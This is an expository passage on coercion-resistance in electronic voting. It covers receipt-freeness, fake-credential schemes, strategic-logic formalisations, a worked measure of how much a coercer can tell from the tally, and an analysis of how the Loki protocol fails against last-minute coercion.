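- **Receipt-freeness:** The voter gets no information that she could use to prove to a coercer how she voted.
- **Coercion-resistance:** The coercer can't become convinced of how she voted, even if she cooperates with him.

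Receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance differ mainly in when the coercer gets involved. *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2006) defines a system as receipt-free if the voter can't produce convincing evidence afterwards of how she voted, and as coercion-resistant if she can't do so even when she and the coercer interact during the vote. A system that emails each voter a signed copy of her ballot is not receipt-free, even if it keeps her vote secret from everyone else, because she can forward the email.

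That difference matters because a coercer does not always need to learn who got the vote. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, list three attacks that can succeed against receipt-free systems:

- **Randomisation:** The coercer makes the voter submit a randomly composed ballot. Neither of them may know whom it supports, but across a district that favours B, it wipes out much of B's lead.
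- **Forced abstention:** The coercer orders her not to vote and checks the public list of people who did.
- **Simulation:** The coercer takes her secret key and votes in her place.

Even the published result can act as a receipt. If the election allows write-in candidates, the employer can tell the worker to write in a particular long string of random letters, then check whether it appears in the results. Its appearance proves that she obeyed and wasted her vote. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model for this reason.

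### A credential that the coercer cannot check

Juels and colleagues' remedy is to let the voter hand over a key that doesn't work. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. At registration, the voter receives a secret credential. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of it next to her name.
2. The employer demands the credential. She invents a false one and gives him that.
3. He casts a vote for A with the false credential, and the system posts the ballot like any other.
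4. When he isn't watching, she votes for B with the real credential, over a connection that hides who she is.
5. The officials who count the votes shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the encrypted list. They drop every ballot without a match, and the comparison does not reveal whose ballot it was.

The employer can see his ballot on the public board but can't find out whether it counted. He does learn how many ballots had bad credentials, so if her credential were the only bad one, he would know that she had cheated him. The scheme therefore needs other ballots with bad credentials, which officials or even outsiders can supply. It is also slow, because the work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters. Juels and colleagues considered it practical only for small elections.

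### Safe disobedience as a strategy

Voters, officials and coercers make up a multi-agent system, so researchers can describe them with the logics used for other agents. In *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the group of agents A has a joint strategy that ensures γ, whatever the other agents do. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. The STIT formulas for the robber described what an agent's present choice guarantees, whereas ATL describes what a group could guarantee with the right strategy.

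An agent can follow a strategy only if it can tell which situation it is in. An employer who can't see a worker's vote can't follow the strategy "fire her if she voted for B, and otherwise keep her." The version of ATL used for voting therefore requires an agent to do the same thing in any two situations that look the same to it. If a vote for A and a vote for B look the same to the employer, he must fire her in both cases or in neither. Without this requirement, strategies could depend on facts hidden from the agents using them, and every secret ballot would count as one the employer could police. The requirement also limits the voter. Unless she knows what the employer can test, she can't follow a plan to hand over a false credential only when he can't test it.

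In 2016, Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, in *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability*, translated the informal definitions from several well-known papers into ATL. One of these definitions came from Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012), whose work first appeared in 2010. For a voter v, a coercer c and two different candidates i and j, the translation is

⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(votedᵥ,ᵢ ∧ G¬K_c¬votedᵥ,ⱼ)

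F means "at some point", G means "from then on", and K_c means "the coercer knows that". With B for i and A for j, the formula means that the voter has a strategy which ensures that at some point she has voted for B, and from then on the coercer never knows that she did not vote for A. A system resists coercion if this holds for every voter and every pair of candidates.

The translation of Juels and colleagues' definition is more demanding because it requires the coercer to believe that she voted for A. Tabatabaei and colleagues had to use belief rather than knowledge, since nobody can know something false. If an employer remains unsure how she voted, the formula above holds but this one does not.

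Knowledge in these formulas is all or nothing, which makes them too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Suppose a system reveals only the final tally. If the worker and everybody else vote for B, the tally shows no votes for A, and the employer knows that she disobeyed. Her strategy has to work whatever the others do, so the formula is false even if a million other people vote and a unanimous result is extremely unlikely. But an employer who is 99% sure that she voted for B doesn't count as knowing it, so the formula could still be true when she has little protection.

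*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) later combined strategic ability with ideas from information theory. Its logic can express some properties in exponentially shorter formulas than ATL with knowledge operators. But the two logics express exactly the same properties, so the newer one can distinguish an employer who is 60% sure from one who is 99% sure only if the older one already could.

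### Checking a system by program

Writing these properties as formulas lets a program check them against a model of a voting system. *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (2023) does this for Selene, a protocol that publishes every vote next to a tracking number. A voter later receives the data she needs to find her own number and check her vote. If someone is coercing her to vote for A, she can instead ask for false data that leads to another person's vote for A, and show that to the coercer.

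The formula used for Selene describes a vulnerability. It holds if the coercer has a strategy such that, if the voter chose a given candidate, he knows this at the end of the election. The model covers voters, a coercer and the election authority, and it allows voters to vote again. It leaves out the cryptography, so proving the formula false would not rule out an attack on Selene's encryption. The model is also simpler than a real election.

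The same paper introduces its method with a small example in which coercion is feasible if the coercer can ensure that the voter eventually gets punished. This condition is too weak, because an employer who fires the worker whatever she does gives her no reason to vote for A. The punishment has to depend on what she did, or at least on what he can find out about it.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes this link explicit in a model inspired by elections in Estonia, where people can vote by internet. The voters in the model can vote by post, over the internet or at a polling station. A lenient coercer punishes a voter only if her receipt shows a forbidden choice or she refuses to show it. A strict coercer punishes her unless the receipt shows the choice he ordered. If the ordered choice is "did not vote", the strict coercer is carrying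 out a forced-abstention attack. If "did not vote" is what he forbids, the lenient coercer is forcing her to take part. For the strict coercer, the formula to check is

AG(not punished ⇒ voted as ordered)

AG means "in every situation that can arise". If the formula is true, every voter who escapes punishment has obeyed, so nobody can safely disobey. This resembles the robber's threat because both include the penalty in the model, but here it also matters what the coercer can observe.

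### How well the coercer can tell

Küsters and colleagues measure resistance on a scale. They compare two ways in which the voter might behave. In the first, she obeys completely, passing on whatever she receives and doing whatever the coercer says. In the second, she follows a counter-strategy meant to achieve her own goal. A system is δ-coercion-resistant if some counter-strategy meets two conditions against every coercer:

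1. The voter achieves her goal with overwhelming probability.
2. Pr(the coercer concludes that she obeyed, when she did) − Pr(he concludes that she obeyed, when she followed the counter-strategy) ≤ δ.

The first condition is necessary because otherwise obedience itself would be a perfect counter-strategy, one that no coercer could tell from obedience.

The smallest possible δ is the coercer's advantage. At 0 he can do no better than guess whether the worker obeyed, and at 1 he can always tell. Suppose again that a system reveals only how many votes A and B received, and that each honest voter picks between them by tossing a fair coin. The worker's counter-strategy is to vote for B.

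If nobody else votes, the tally is her vote, and the employer's advantage is 1. Suppose one honest voter also votes. If she obeys, A gets one or two votes, each with probability 1/2, and if she disobeys, A gets zero or one, again with probability 1/2 each. The employer does best if he concludes that she obeyed when A has two votes and that she disobeyed otherwise. He then concludes that she obeyed half the time when she did and never when she didn't, so his advantage is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2.

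With three honest voters, the probabilities are:

| Votes for A | If she obeys | If she votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0 |

Suppose the employer concludes that she obeyed whenever A has at least three votes. He reaches that conclusion with probability 1/2 if she obeyed and 1/8 if she didn't, so his advantage is 3/8. A threshold of two votes gives the same advantage, 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8, and no other rule does better.

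If n honest voters each vote by coin toss, the advantage equals the probability of the most likely split among them, which is about √(2/(πn)) when n is large. It is about 0.08 for a hundred voters and 0.008 for ten thousand.

Whatever rule the employer uses to decide whom to fire, disobeying can raise the worker's risk of being fired by at most δ. If losing her job is worth −1000 to her and voting for B is worth 10, she does better by disobeying as long as δ is below 0.01, which takes about 6,400 honest voters in this example. A worse threat would require a smaller δ, and therefore more honest voters, so no fixed value of δ is safe for everyone.

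Juels and colleagues use a slightly different test, in which a coin decides whether the voter obeys or evades, and the coercer has to guess which. They compare his success with that of a coercer facing an ideal system that reveals only the tally. The system passes if the real coercer does at most negligibly better. A system that reveals only the tally therefore passes even with a single voter, whose vote everyone can read off the result. This makes sense for judging a designer, who can't control what the tally reveals. The measure by Küsters and colleagues is more useful to the voter, because it includes every source of risk.

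Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to two proposed systems. Bingo Voting resisted coercion as well as an ideal system would. ThreeBallot did significantly worse, even with the short ballots its designers had relied on.

In *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, Haines and Smyth (2019) examined four definitions, including those of Juels and colleagues and of Küsters and colleagues. They found only one suitable, though it required burdensome calculations about the possible combinations of votes.

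### What the coercer knows and can reach

The fair coins in the example represent the coercer's uncertainty about the other voters. If he knows that each of the three has a 90% chance of choosing A, his advantage rises from 3/8 to 0.729. If he is certain how all of them will vote, it is 1. Juels and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any voting system, because the tally hides a voter's choice only if the coercer is uncertain about the other votes.

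The example also has only one target. Suppose the employer threatens 20 workers in a district with 100 honest voters, and all 20 either obey or vote for B together. The tallies in these two cases differ by 20 votes instead of one, and the employer's advantage in telling them apart is about 0.95. A system that protects a single threatened worker fairly well may therefore do little against a threat to fire all 20 if A gets too few votes.

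The definitions also limit what the coercer can see and control. Juels and colleagues assume that he can't intercept the real credential at registration, controls only a minority of the officials who count the votes, and can't tell who has voted. They also assume he can't watch the voter's screen continuously, because she needs a private moment to use the real credential. These assumptions are hard to guarantee when the coercer lives with the voter.

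The cryptographer David Chaum and colleagues allow a much stronger coercer, who may learn all of the voter's secrets and watch everything she does with the system except her contact with certain helpers, whom they call hedgehogs. But they accept that a powerful coercer can always stop someone from voting. For example, a husband who locks his wife in a room on election day blocks her alternatives without needing to observe her vote.

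### A proposed system that failed

Some designs let a voter replace a vote cast under pressure by voting again later. This doesn't help if the coercer turns up just before the polls close. Loki, a protocol published in 2024, was meant to solve this problem by letting the voter's moment of privacy come before the coercion as well as after it. In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found that Loki failed both conditions of the definition by Küsters and colleagues.

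In Loki, each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, to which a trusted server adds dummy ballots. With every new ballot, the voter includes an encrypted list of the earlier ones that she cast freely. The server accepts the ballot if the list is right. If the list is wrong, the server treats the ballot as coerced and follows it with a fresh encryption of her last free vote. A coerced voter therefore gives the coercer a wrong list.

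However, the coercer can guess the right list. Suppose the record contains two ballots and he expects that she has voted freely at most once. That leaves three possible lists: neither ballot, only the first, or only the second. He casts three votes for A, one with each list, and the server accepts one of them as her free choice. This breaks the first condition, because she followed the counter-strategy and her vote still went to A.

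Qiao and colleagues used data from Estonia's 2021 local election to estimate how well this would work. About 95% of the voters in their model voted only once. If Loki's server added dummy ballots at the same rate, as its designers recommended, about 84% of the records would hold fewer than three ballots. A coercer with time for three attempts would then succeed at least 80.5% of the time, and one with time for a single attempt at least 26.8% of the time. Estonia does not use Loki, so these figures assume that Loki's users would vote as Estonians do.

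The second condition failed because a coercer who orders someone not to vote can detect when she has complied.

Qiao and colleagues also prove more generally that no system in a large class, which includes all the well-known designs, can prevent last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. Without that secret, the authorities may be unable to distinguish the voter from a coercer who holds her key and can guess her voting history. Their repaired version of Loki goes back to secret credentials. It counts votes more efficiently than the scheme by Juels and colleagues but requires more trust in the server. Voters must also hide a credential and lie convincingly under pressure, which are burdens that Loki was meant to remove.

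Other designers have decided that full protection requires giving up too much. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) proposes a system that guards against simple demands, such as "show me your receipt". It accepts imperfect resistance to other forms of coercion so that the count is reliable and people can understand the procedure. It argues that postal votes and smartphones already let voters prove how they voted, and that large vote-buying schemes tend to become public. The first point is a good reason not to expect perfection, but it is less help to a voter whose family is pressuring her.

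### Why the voter's wishes do not matter

All of these definitions can be applied without knowing what the voter wanted. The formula by Tabatabaei and colleagues covers every pair of candidates, and Juels and colleagues require their test to work however the voter makes her choice. A designer can therefore check what a system makes possible before anyone has formed an intention. By contrast, Mao and Gratch's rule for orders requires evidence of prior intention because it is used to judge whether one agent forced another on a particular occasion.

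Whether a system resists coercion doesn't settle whether a particular voter was coerced. A worker who already supports A may vote for A gladly in a system with no protection, and then nobody has forced her. Another may vote for A against her will in a well-protected system because she wrongly believes that her employer can see her ballot. Most people would say that he coerced her. A safe way to disobey is of little use to a voter who doesn't know about it or doesn't trust it.

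The same test applies to a dispatcher that threatens to withhold jobs from a courier if it takes the free road. The courier can ignore the threat if the dispatcher sees only that the parcel arrived, but not if the dispatcher can read the van's location log. The shop's owner needs a detailed log to find out whether the dispatcher forced the courier to do anything, but if the dispatcher can read that log too, it serves as a receipt showing that the courier obeyed. The owner would do better to keep a log that the dispatcher can't read, and make sure the courier knows that the dispatcher can't read it.
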